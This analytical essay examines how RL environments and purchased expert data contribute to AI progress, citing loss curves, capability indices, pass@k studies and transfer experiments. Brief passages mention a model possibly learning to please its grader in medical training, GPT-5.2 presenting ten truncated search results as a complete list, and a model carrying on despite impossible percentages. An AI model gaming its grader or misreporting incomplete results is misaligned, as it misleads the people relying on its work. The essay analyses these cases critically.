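In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025; not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) drew a different lesson from the same purchases. He was more interested in why labs have to train banking skills into models one at a time than in whether models lack them. His argument is aimed at people who both expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon and have high hopes for the current expansion of RL. By AGI he means, roughly, AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

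Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, it is pointless to train them beforehand to use Excel or a web browser, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might ever need.

Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and a worker's week contains hundreds of such small judgements. A separate training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved, while a new employee needs only a few corrections.

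Patel does expect AGI within a decade or two, and he thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years. In early 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described how developers still had to retrain a model on everything it had already learned whenever they wanted to add something new.

### Training a skill once

Building skills into a model may still be worthwhile even if models can learn them later, because a skill trained in once is there for every customer. Amodei made this point about pretraining and RL together, saying that once a model has learned the skills, it has them. Suppose a self-teaching model needed $10 of computing per customer to learn what is in the $2.9 million batch above. Buying the batch would be cheaper beyond 290,000 customers.

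Patel anticipated this reply and agrees that fluency with browsers and terminals is worth building into models, but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs depends on skills specific to one company. His argument is strong for the macrophage example but weak for Excel, which works the same way in every bank.

In his essay, he expects future AGIs to copy and merge what they learn. If one copy could learn Excel at work and pass the skill to all the others, training it in beforehand would save very little. The main reason to buy training tasks would then be timing. A lab that expects such a learner in 2028 still has customers to serve for two years, and a modest batch of tasks can earn back its cost well before then. So a lab could reasonably buy heavily while believing that models will learn on the job in a few years, though heavy buying would be odd if it expected this within months.

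Patel also considers the idea that labs are using RL to build an AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn as people do. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that humans have failed to solve for most of a century. He also asks why, if that were the plan, labs would train models to make a consultant's slides. The likely reason is that they want to sell to the firms that employ consultants.

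The argument about children is less convincing, since engineers regularly build machines to do things they can't do themselves. A long reply from a reader beneath the essay adds that AI only needs to speed up ordinary research. If models could write nearly all the code and help interpret experiments, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3.

### Training for breadth

Amodei's main reply to Patel was that Anthropic buys environments for variety, in the hope that the model will generalise, rather than to cover every skill. He compared this with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from perhaps a billion words of mostly literary text, and getting better at that text did little for other tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad collection of web pages, and it began to generalise. Amodei recalled that if the model was given a list of house sizes and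 prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, though it had never been trained on that exact task. He thinks RL is following the same course, from competition mathematics to code to many other kinds of work.

If that is right, Patel need not treat learning on the job and training beforehand as alternatives, because enough varied training beforehand would produce the ability to learn. The model would learn within its context, the text it can take into account at one time, without any change to its weights. Amodei noted that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the same bet a fair hearing and says it is an open empirical question whether RL generalises that far.

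What labs buy could help answer this question. A lab that wanted breadth for its own sake would buy unrelated tasks from across the economy, including low-paid jobs, while a lab that wanted coverage would start with the most lucrative work. The public evidence looks more like coverage. Huang and Wang describe Anthropic and OpenAI working down from the most valuable fields, such as finance and law, and note that OpenAI built its GDPval test around 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs concentrate on what is valuable and measurable. But a lab could want both breadth and coverage, and paid work offers plenty of variety, so the buying pattern weakens Amodei's account without refuting it.

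A better test would be to take two models with the same pretraining, train one on many more kinds of environment than the other, and compare how fast each picks up an unfamiliar job with no further training. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers general agentic skill as one possible explanation for a burst of rapid progress in 2026. He also lists others, such as an unusually large increase in training compute, so the burst alone can't show whether general agentic skill caused it.

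### Filling the gaps one at a time

Perhaps a lab doesn't need a human-like learner. It could look through records of its models at work, find what they do badly, build environments for those skills and include them in the next training run. The reader who replied to Patel treats the lab and its models as a collective that learns this way. The collective might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to master a job, but it could still finish sooner with tens of thousands of copies of a model gathering data. The same reader concedes that this wouldn't work for a skill such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

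The table estimates how much this would cost. Some training teams told Huang and Wang that 10,000 to 100,000 good enough examples can make a model fairly good in a narrow field, and the table counts each GDPval occupation as one such field. It uses the usual price range of $200 to $2,000 per task and Mechanize's $2,400 for computing.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per occupation | 10,000 | 100,000 |
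| Price and computing per task | $2,600 | $4,400 |
| Cost per occupation | $26 million | $440 million |
| Cost for 44 occupations | $1.1 billion | $19.4 billion |

Even the high figure is about what OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. The estimate is crude, since most occupations contain more than one narrow field and "fairly good" may not be good enough for a client. Mercor gave Huang and Wang a much less encouraging estimate, that the leading labs have only 2 to 5% of the data they need, which would mean acquiring another 19 to 49 times what they have now. Mercor sells this data, so it has a strong incentive to think that most of the work remains.

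So an AI lab could probably afford to fill many of the gaps at the level of occupations. The macrophage gap, however, is specific to one laboratory, and the data from filling it may be useless to another. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom makes the related objection that a company that trained a new model every month on successful coding sessions might get a very powerful coding agent, but would not have solved continual learning.

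Whether that matters depends on which half of Patel's idea of AGI one cares about. Gap-filling doesn't produce a system that learns as a person does, so his conclusion stands if that is what AGI means. But gap-filling might go a long way toward automating 95% of knowledge work, even without such a system. How far depends on how much of that work is common to many employers, which nobody seems to have measured.

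### Better environments and the existing trend

Patel took the purchases as a sign that AGI is further off. Others have taken them as a sign that performance will jump once labs obtain good RL environments, arguing that the ones used so far have been poor.

Greenblatt thinks this counts the same improvement twice. He expects that much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 already came from labs getting better environments. A steady trend consists of many advances that each feel like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and progress would have slowed without them. If labs now put more effort into environments, they take that effort from other projects that were probably almost as useful. He also doesn't expect a sudden change when AI can build environments by itself, because it will first help people build mediocre ones for a while. He counts perhaps two developments in 20 years that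 clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale, and possibly large-scale generative pretraining.

This is a persuasive argument against inferring a sudden leap from a bigger budget. It is less useful for predicting the trend itself, which has already sped up once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and connects the change with reasoning models and the shift to RL. The dates match only roughly, since OpenAI didn't release o1 until September 2024. Greenblatt accepts that RL and reasoning models probably pushed progress in 2025 somewhat above trend. But his argument is about better environments within RL, so it could hold even if the original shift to RL sped up progress.

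If the trend depends on a continuing supply of better environments, a lab that stopped buying or building them and relied on pretraining alone would fall behind the trend. The purchases would then be necessary for keeping pace, but step 6 of the opening argument requires a stronger kind of necessity.

### Is algorithmic progress really progress in data?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing and "algorithmic progress", meaning whatever computing doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that this second part cuts the training compute needed to reach the same capability about sixfold each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the name a bit of a misnomer, since the savings may come from better algorithms or better data.

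In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data accounts for most algorithmic progress. He observes that Qwen3, a Chinese model released in 2025, is vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. He attributes the difference almost entirely to a larger training set that is much closer to the tasks people test models on. He also attributes part of the improvement to billions of dollars paid to experts.

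Millidge compares the effort to the expert systems of an earlier era of AI, when programmers turned specialists' reasoning into explicit rules. Now specialists supply examples and a model learns to imitate them. He became slightly more inclined to think AGI is far off because so much effort is necessary, and Patel quotes him in support of the dilemma. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because an expert system could apply only the rules people had written, while even the small models in the banking trial described earlier improved on tasks they had not trained on.

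Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed testing old and new model designs on old and new datasets, with computing held fixed, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such an experiment at small scale, using a public model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computing needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, while better models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

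That supports Millidge's view that data matters, but not that experts do. Most of the datasets were selections from the same web crawl, and the experiment didn't test material written by professionals. It probably couldn't have detected much benefit from such material anyway. One dataset, the Pile, contains medical papers, legal opinions and patents, and it did worse than a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. This is probably because the benchmarks mostly ask multiple-choice questions in ordinary web English, which don't test whether a model can draft a contract.

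Another problem is that the gains from careful filtering may shrink in larger models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text. Some improvements in model design instead save more as computing grows. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to such improvements, which a small experiment would largely miss. The MIT work measures how well a model predicts text, while the other study measures benchmark scores, so the two results don't directly conflict.

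The 12-fold gain came entirely within pretraining, which is what matters most about it for the argument from spending. The results of pretraining depend heavily on the text used. A lab could add the bankers' workbooks and the physicians' replies to its next pretraining corpus, and the resulting model might then need less post-training to do some professional tasks. The purchased data could therefore make later pretraining different from earlier pretraining, contrary to the assumption in Step 5.

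## How much professional skill comes from training after pretraining?

OpenAI and Anthropic recently published figures that help separate what pretraining contributes from what later training adds. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

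Pachocki and Kaplan were both writing about safety. Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits for loss, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out too much, because it describes the raw pretrained model and doesn't depend on RL. That is a drawback when setting limits, but it is useful here, because if two models have the same loss and one is far more capable, most of the difference probably comes from something other than pretraining.

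### Same loss, different ability

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

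**loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n**

A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40.5%. A loss of 0.876 corresponds to about 41.6%.

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table gives Kaplan's figures, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and Epoch AI's own published scores for the same models. "Claude 3.6" is the usual nickname for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

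| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | " | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | " | 140 | 141.8 |

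Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points on Anthropic's version of the index and 18 on Epoch's, with hardly any change in loss. Before reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch's index was rising by about six points a year. At that rate, an 18-point gain would have taken about three years. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored about ten points lower. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

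The 90% intervals for Epoch's scores of GPT-4o (124 to 131) and o3 (145 to 149) don't overlap, so the gap between those models is secure. The gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 is uncertain because the interval for 3.6 starts at 129.9.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning (RL) with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Some of that gain may come from the extra time o3 spends writing out long reasoning before it answers, which GPT-4o doesn't do. But o3 learned to use that time well through RL, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from each.

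Better pretraining helped too. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, yet it scored about nine points above GPT-4o on Epoch's index. OpenAI also changed its post-training, so better pretraining may not account for all nine points.

DeepSeek's open models offer a cleaner comparison, because the company built four of them on the same pretrained model. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, a score of 133.1. The March 2025 version of V3, with improved post-training, scored 137.1. R1, the reasoning model from January 2025, scored 139.7, and its May 2025 update scored 142.0. Post-training and longer reasoning therefore account for the spread of about nine points.

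Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's data show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. But the two models are 27 points apart on Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses but are 21 points apart. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

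The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable than the others because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict, so a model that predicts the code equally well overall would have an 11% higher loss per token. That increase would hide a large improvement, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph doesn't correct for the change. Kaplan's comparison isn't affected because GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 all use the newer tokenizer. OpenAI also admits that its held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

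### Does later training only harness what pretraining supplies?

Pachocki, by contrast, writes that the various methods AI developers use are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large corpus. Raschka similarly writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software, with its tools and instructions, lets it apply the knowledge.

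Gains from pretraining have not run out. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would take about 15 months at the old rate and about two months at the new one.

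The index didn't start to rise much faster in the first half of 2026, though it should have if loss alone drove capability. The record rose from 155.1 in December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro, to 162.5 in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5. That is about 15 points a year, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch finds since September 2024. The period is short, the two record-holders come from different companies, and a model with lower loss may need months of post-training before the benefit shows. Still, a sevenfold change in the loss measure with no visible change in the index's pace suggests that the two are only loosely linked, at least in the short run.

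Kaplan's figures don't refute Pachocki, however. If RL brings out abilities that a pretrained model already has in weak form, two models with equal loss can score very differently because one has had more RL. In early 2025, GPT-4.5 may already have had weak forms of the abilities behind GPT-5.5's performance, and OpenAI may have spent the next 14 months learning how to bring them out. But if harnessing those abilities can add 21 points, it is a large part of the work.

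Kaplan also expects that a limit on loss would lead labs to pretrain smaller models and post-train them more heavily. That worry makes sense only if post-training can make up for some missing pretraining. Kaplan sees Anthropic's internal results, but is also arguing against a rival's proposal.

### Why these figures can't isolate expert data

None of this shows how much the bankers and physicians contributed. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI added RL on mathematics and code, longer reasoning and better training methods, and it was also buying more expert data. Because these changes overlapped, comparing the two models can't separate their effects.

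The experts' share of the jump may not have been large. DeepSeek trained R1 with RL mainly on mathematics, code, science and logic problems that had checkable answers, yet R1 beat the original V3 by more than six points, so a lab can evidently get a good part of the jump without hiring investment bankers.

The available measures are also poorly suited to the question. OpenAI's loss figures come from computer code, so they don't show how well a model predicts a medical chart or a credit agreement. Many of the benchmarks behind the capability index test mathematics, science and programming. A model could become much better at writing discharge plans without changing either number. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, but that count doesn't separate environments built around professionals' work from coding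 exercises.

A lab could measure this by training two copies of the same pretrained model, one with a batch of expert data and the other with the same amount of RL on mathematics and code, and then testing both on new professional tasks. Labs that run ablations on the data they buy presumably know something close to the answer, but outsiders have to rely on smaller experiments.

### Medical training with and without physicians

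Gunjal and colleagues held pretraining fixed in their medical experiments by starting every model from the same open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their main training set contains about 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o, rather than physicians, wrote the rubrics for these prompts from reference answers in existing datasets, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula multiplies his base deficit, a measure of how far the blood's chemistry is off balance, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. But the reference answer recommends only about 150 milliequivalents at first, because correcting the imbalance too quickly can do harm. GPT-4o's rubric assigns a weight of 5 to applying the formula, 5 to recommending about 150, and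 4 to explaining why the first correction should be partial. A model that knew only the formula would earn some of the marks but recommend about five times the reference dose.

To find out what the rubrics added, Gunjal and colleagues also trained models with a grader that rated each answer from 1 to 10. Compared with this grader, the rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms. They ran further tests on a smaller set of about 3,500 to 4,000 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had written rubrics. The table shows how the trained model scored depending on what the grader was given.

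| What the grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| An overall rating, with no other help | 23.9% |
| An overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no reference answer | 31.9% |
| Rubrics written by GPT-4o, no reference answer | 34.2% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by o3-mini from reference answers | 35.9% |

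Most of the benefit of rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' results seems to have come from breaking the judgement into separate criteria. Even a Qwen model no larger than the one being trained wrote rubrics that raised the score by eight points over a plain rating. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, and o3-mini did write better rubrics when it had the reference answers, but the physicians' rubrics beat GPT-4o's unaided ones by only 0.6 points. Chance could easily account for that gap, since what appears to be the same setup, o3-mini with reference answers, scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another.

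Paying physicians can still be worthwhile for labs. GPT-4o was much stronger than the model it was helping to train, so it could spot many of that model's errors by itself. A lab training the strongest model has no stronger one to write the rubrics. Experts should be most useful when the model makes mistakes that other models also miss.

Gunjal and colleagues also found that the score stayed at 37.2% when they removed the criteria about likely mistakes, which they call pitfalls. They suspect that the model-written pitfalls were poor, because anticipating common or serious failures often takes human intuition and expertise. The insurance adjuster who knows which footnote people miss may supply a criterion that a language model wouldn't think of.

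The size of the medical gains is also uncertain. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training and in the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly. That can't explain all of the improvement, because models that Gunjal and colleagues trained with science rubrics also scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than the models trained on plain ratings on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The experiments also didn't include a model trained on the same amount of mathematics, so some of the improvement might have come from RL of any kind.

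### What the banking models may have learned

Banking is a harder test because the model has to produce files that a client could use. Lau and colleagues drew on 502 investment bankers for their benchmark, which has an average of about 150 criteria per task. Bankers reviewed work by leading models from early 2026, all of which had been through extensive post-training, and judged none of it ready to send to a client. A model can meet half the criteria and still leave a senior banker with hours of corrections.

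In the training trial described earlier, RL raised the two small models' average scores from 1% to 13% and from 3% to 12%. These are large relative gains, but the models may have learned little about banking, since before training they often failed to produce a usable file. Suppose a model saves a usable workbook in one attempt out of ten and earns 12% of the marks whenever it does, so its average is 1.2%. If RL teaches it to save a usable workbook every time, its average rises to 12%, even though the workbooks are no better.

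The trial's published averages don't show how much of the gain came from models producing a usable file more often. One could check by comparing only the attempts that produced a usable file, before and after training. If the average among those attempts also rose, the models had learned to build better workbooks, not just to finish more of them.

Learning to finish a task is different from learning to model a merger. It is useful, since a bank can't use a workbook that an analyst never saves, but a lab that wanted to teach only that could use cheaper tasks than these.

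The two models also finished with about the same score, even though one has eight times as many parameters as the other and started higher. With just 20 test tasks, that could easily be luck, but the result gives no sign that the larger model's better pretraining led to a larger gain.

### New skill or more dependable skill?

The same uncertainty exists in research on RL in general. If a model builds a balanced merger workbook in 2% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards, it may have learned the skill during training, or it may already have had the skill and become more reliable.

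Researchers often study this question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. By the formula given earlier, a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@64 of about 73%.

Training can improve pass@1 while making pass@64 worse. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. After RL, it has a 60% chance per attempt on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30, because training has concentrated its attempts on a few approaches that usually work. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 42%, while pass@64 falls from about 96% to 70%.

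| Attempts per problem | Pretrained model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

With a single attempt per problem, the model scores much higher after RL than before it, which suggests that RL taught it a great deal. The scores are equal at about 24 attempts, and with 64 attempts the model from before RL scores higher, which suggests that RL narrowed what the model can do.

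*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossing in real models. It compared pretrained models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The pretrained models could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained versions solved. These results fit Pachocki's word "harnessing" well.

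A model given 128 attempts may reach a correct answer by guessing. On a true-or-false question, random guessing would achieve a pass@8 above 99%. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the pretrained models' correct answers to the hardest mathematics problems, and for most of the problems they checked, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning. In programming, a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a good set of tests, and it is even less likely to satisfy 167 criteria for a merger workbook.

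Their study also found that a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model could solve problems that its pretrained version could not, even with many attempts. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model something it could not produce itself, whereas a basic form of RL learns only from the model's own attempts. This seems to conflict with the medical results, where fine-tuning on expert answers did much worse than RL. One possible explanation is that the stronger model's examples include every step of the reasoning, while a physician's reply to a patient leaves most of it out. If so, a lab that wants demonstrations to teach new skills should pay experts to write out their reasoning as well as their answers.

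### When RL has produced new skill

Yue and colleagues tested the RL runs available in early 2025, most of which were fairly short and confined to one kind of problem. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA ran RL for longer and on more kinds of problem. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model can eventually stop learning, so they periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version.

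The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, which is the result a pass@k test should give if training added a new skill. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On mathematics, where it was already strong, more training sometimes reduced the success rate over many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the starting model had already been fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, so *ProRL* shows what long RL can add to pretraining and demonstrations together.

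It is hard to be sure a skill is new when a model has read much of the internet. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing functions with meaningless names, each of which changed a string of letters. They first taught a model the individual functions, then used RL to train it on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned how to combine functions it already knew, and could then solve problems that chained more functions than it had seen in training. RL on single functions didn't produce this ability, and neither did supervised fine-tuning on the same combinations.

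Much professional work has this structure. An analyst who can calculate a share price premium, build a debt schedule and balance a balance sheet still has to combine them in one workbook without losing track. Simple arithmetic shows why training that only makes each step more dependable can then look like a new skill. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each must be right, and errors are independent:

| Success rate per step | One attempt at the whole job | At least one success in 64 attempts |
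|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 28% |
| 99% | 61% | Almost 100% |

If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it can do every part of the job but will almost never complete it, even in 64 tries. On a pass@64 test, it would appear to lack the skill. At 99% per step, it completes the job more often than not. The finished workbook is then a new result, even though the model could already do each step. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real errors are rarely independent and a good analyst goes back to fix them. Still, they suggest that whether training appears to add a new skill or make an existing one more dependable depends partly on the length of the task tested.

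Other experiments vary pretraining and RL separately, which isn't possible with commercial models. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The pretraining problems took two to ten steps to solve. RL raised pass@128 when the RL problems took slightly more steps than that. It did little when pretraining had already covered the problems well or when they were much too long.

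They also changed how often a particular kind of story appeared in pretraining. When a model had seen almost none, RL failed to extend its reasoning to that setting. Once such stories made up about 1% of the pretraining problems, RL worked well. The 1% figure comes from tiny models and arithmetic stories, so it would be unwise to apply it to contract law. But the general result describes pretraining's role more precisely than "harnessing" does. Pretraining may need to provide some exposure to a setting for RL to build on, though a little may be enough.

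Training can sometimes teach a model to solve problems it failed completely at the start. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied programming problems that a model couldn't solve in 128 attempts. They first rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed, then only for passing all of them. After a long stretch with almost no success, it suddenly learned to solve the problems. A professional's rubric awards partial credit in a similar way. As described earlier, partial credit didn't work for Prakash and Buvanesh's model on its graph problem, but easier versions of the problem did. Whether partial credit works therefore seems to depend on whether the partial score leads towards a full solution.

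### What the buyers' success rates imply

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model already completes 2 or 3% of the time. Before any training on such a task, the model would usually succeed at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). So when a lab first trains on the task, it is mostly paying to make the model succeed much more often at something it can already do occasionally.

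Over many rounds of training, these gains can add up to new abilities. As a model becomes dependable at tasks it used to complete 2% of the time, some that it never completed may rise to 2%, and the lab can start training on those. After ten such rounds, the model may do work that the original pretrained model wouldn't have produced in a million attempts. Someone who compared each version only with the one before it would miss this change, because each round would make the model more reliable without teaching it anything new as measured by pass@128.

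Dependability may matter more to clients than the debate suggests. In mathematics, a computer can check 64 proofs and keep the correct one, so a rare success is useful. But nobody at a bank will read 64 merger workbooks to find the one that balances, and a patient gets only one discharge plan. A model that succeeds 60% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting five jobs right in a row, while one that succeeds 95% of the time has a 77% chance. A pretrained model that can draft a sound discharge plan once in 50 attempts lacks the skill a hospital needs, and by that standard post-training supplies much of it.

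The studies that address the question most directly use puzzles, code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Lau and colleagues' banking tasks would allow a similar test of professional work. One could give the Qwen models, before any training on these tasks, 64 or 128 attempts at each of the 20 held-out tasks and see whether their best workbook matches what the trained models typically produce. If it does, the bankers' tasks mainly taught the models to do regularly what they could already do occasionally. If even the best of 128 falls short, RL on a few dozen tasks added something the pretrained models could hardly produce by themselves.

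## Does training on one job's tasks carry over to other jobs?

A lab that trains a model on merger workbooks wants the same training to make the model better at budgets, legal memos and discharge plans. Researchers use *transfer* to mean improvement on kinds of tasks that were not in the training. The amount of transfer largely determines how much expert data a lab has to buy.

By the rough estimate given earlier, filling the gaps in one occupation would cost $26 million to $440 million. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists 923 occupations, so buying data for each one separately would cost $24 billion to $406 billion. Many of those jobs are mostly physical, but data for even a quarter of the list would cost roughly $6 billion to $100 billion. If training on a few dozen varied jobs improved performance on the rest, as Amodei is betting, a lab could stop buying data much sooner.

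### A simulated support desk

Surge AI has published one of the most direct tests. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, where the model works on the support desk. It has 23 tools for tasks such as finding orders, checking that parts fit together and processing returns. The shop has over 2,500 records, including customers, orders and warranties, and they are as untidy as real company data. Some timestamps conflict, and a search can stop at ten results without indicating that there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for one product, it received exactly ten, going back only to November 18, and presented them as the full list.

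Experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each. One criterion is that the answer points out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. The team trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks with a version of GRPO. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and its score was the share of criteria it met. After one pass through the tasks, it met every criterion on 36.76% of 150 held-out tasks, up from 25.37%. That put it above Claude Opus 4.5 and almost level with GPT-5.1.

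The team then tried the model on four tests from outside CoreCraft:

| Test | What the model does | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | Works on the same support desk | 25.4% | 36.8% | 11.4 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Serves another shop's customers | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon | Does long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
| BFCL Parallel | Calls several tools at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
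| BFCL Simple | Makes simple tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

The retail test is close to the training, so a gain there is unsurprising. Toolathlon is more informative because its 108 tasks include work further from the training, such as marking students' assignments and managing servers. After training, the model solved 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10, and 38 in at least one run, up from 32. Much of what carried over was therefore greater reliability on tasks the model could already do occasionally.

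Mehta and colleagues think the transfer came from varied tasks, expert rubrics and realistic workflows, but they didn't train a second copy of the model on cheaper synthetic tasks or with simpler rubrics to test this. They used only one model and one pass through the data. Surge also sells environments like this one. They report that the Toolathlon gains were broadest on tasks structured like CoreCraft's, but they break down only the trained model's scores by category, so readers can't see which categories improved. All four outside tests measure the use of software tools, and none requires a diagnosis or a legal opinion.

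A second Surge experiment tested transfer between less similar kinds of work. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of which included programming. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of problems from real code repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

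The office tasks are very unlikely to have taught the model how those repositories work, but they may have taught it better working habits. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of the code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and its changes added about a quarter as many lines as before. Something similar happened in an office task about how often homepage clicks led to store visits. The trained model divided visits by clicks, whereas the untrained model divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100%, noted that this was strange and carried on.

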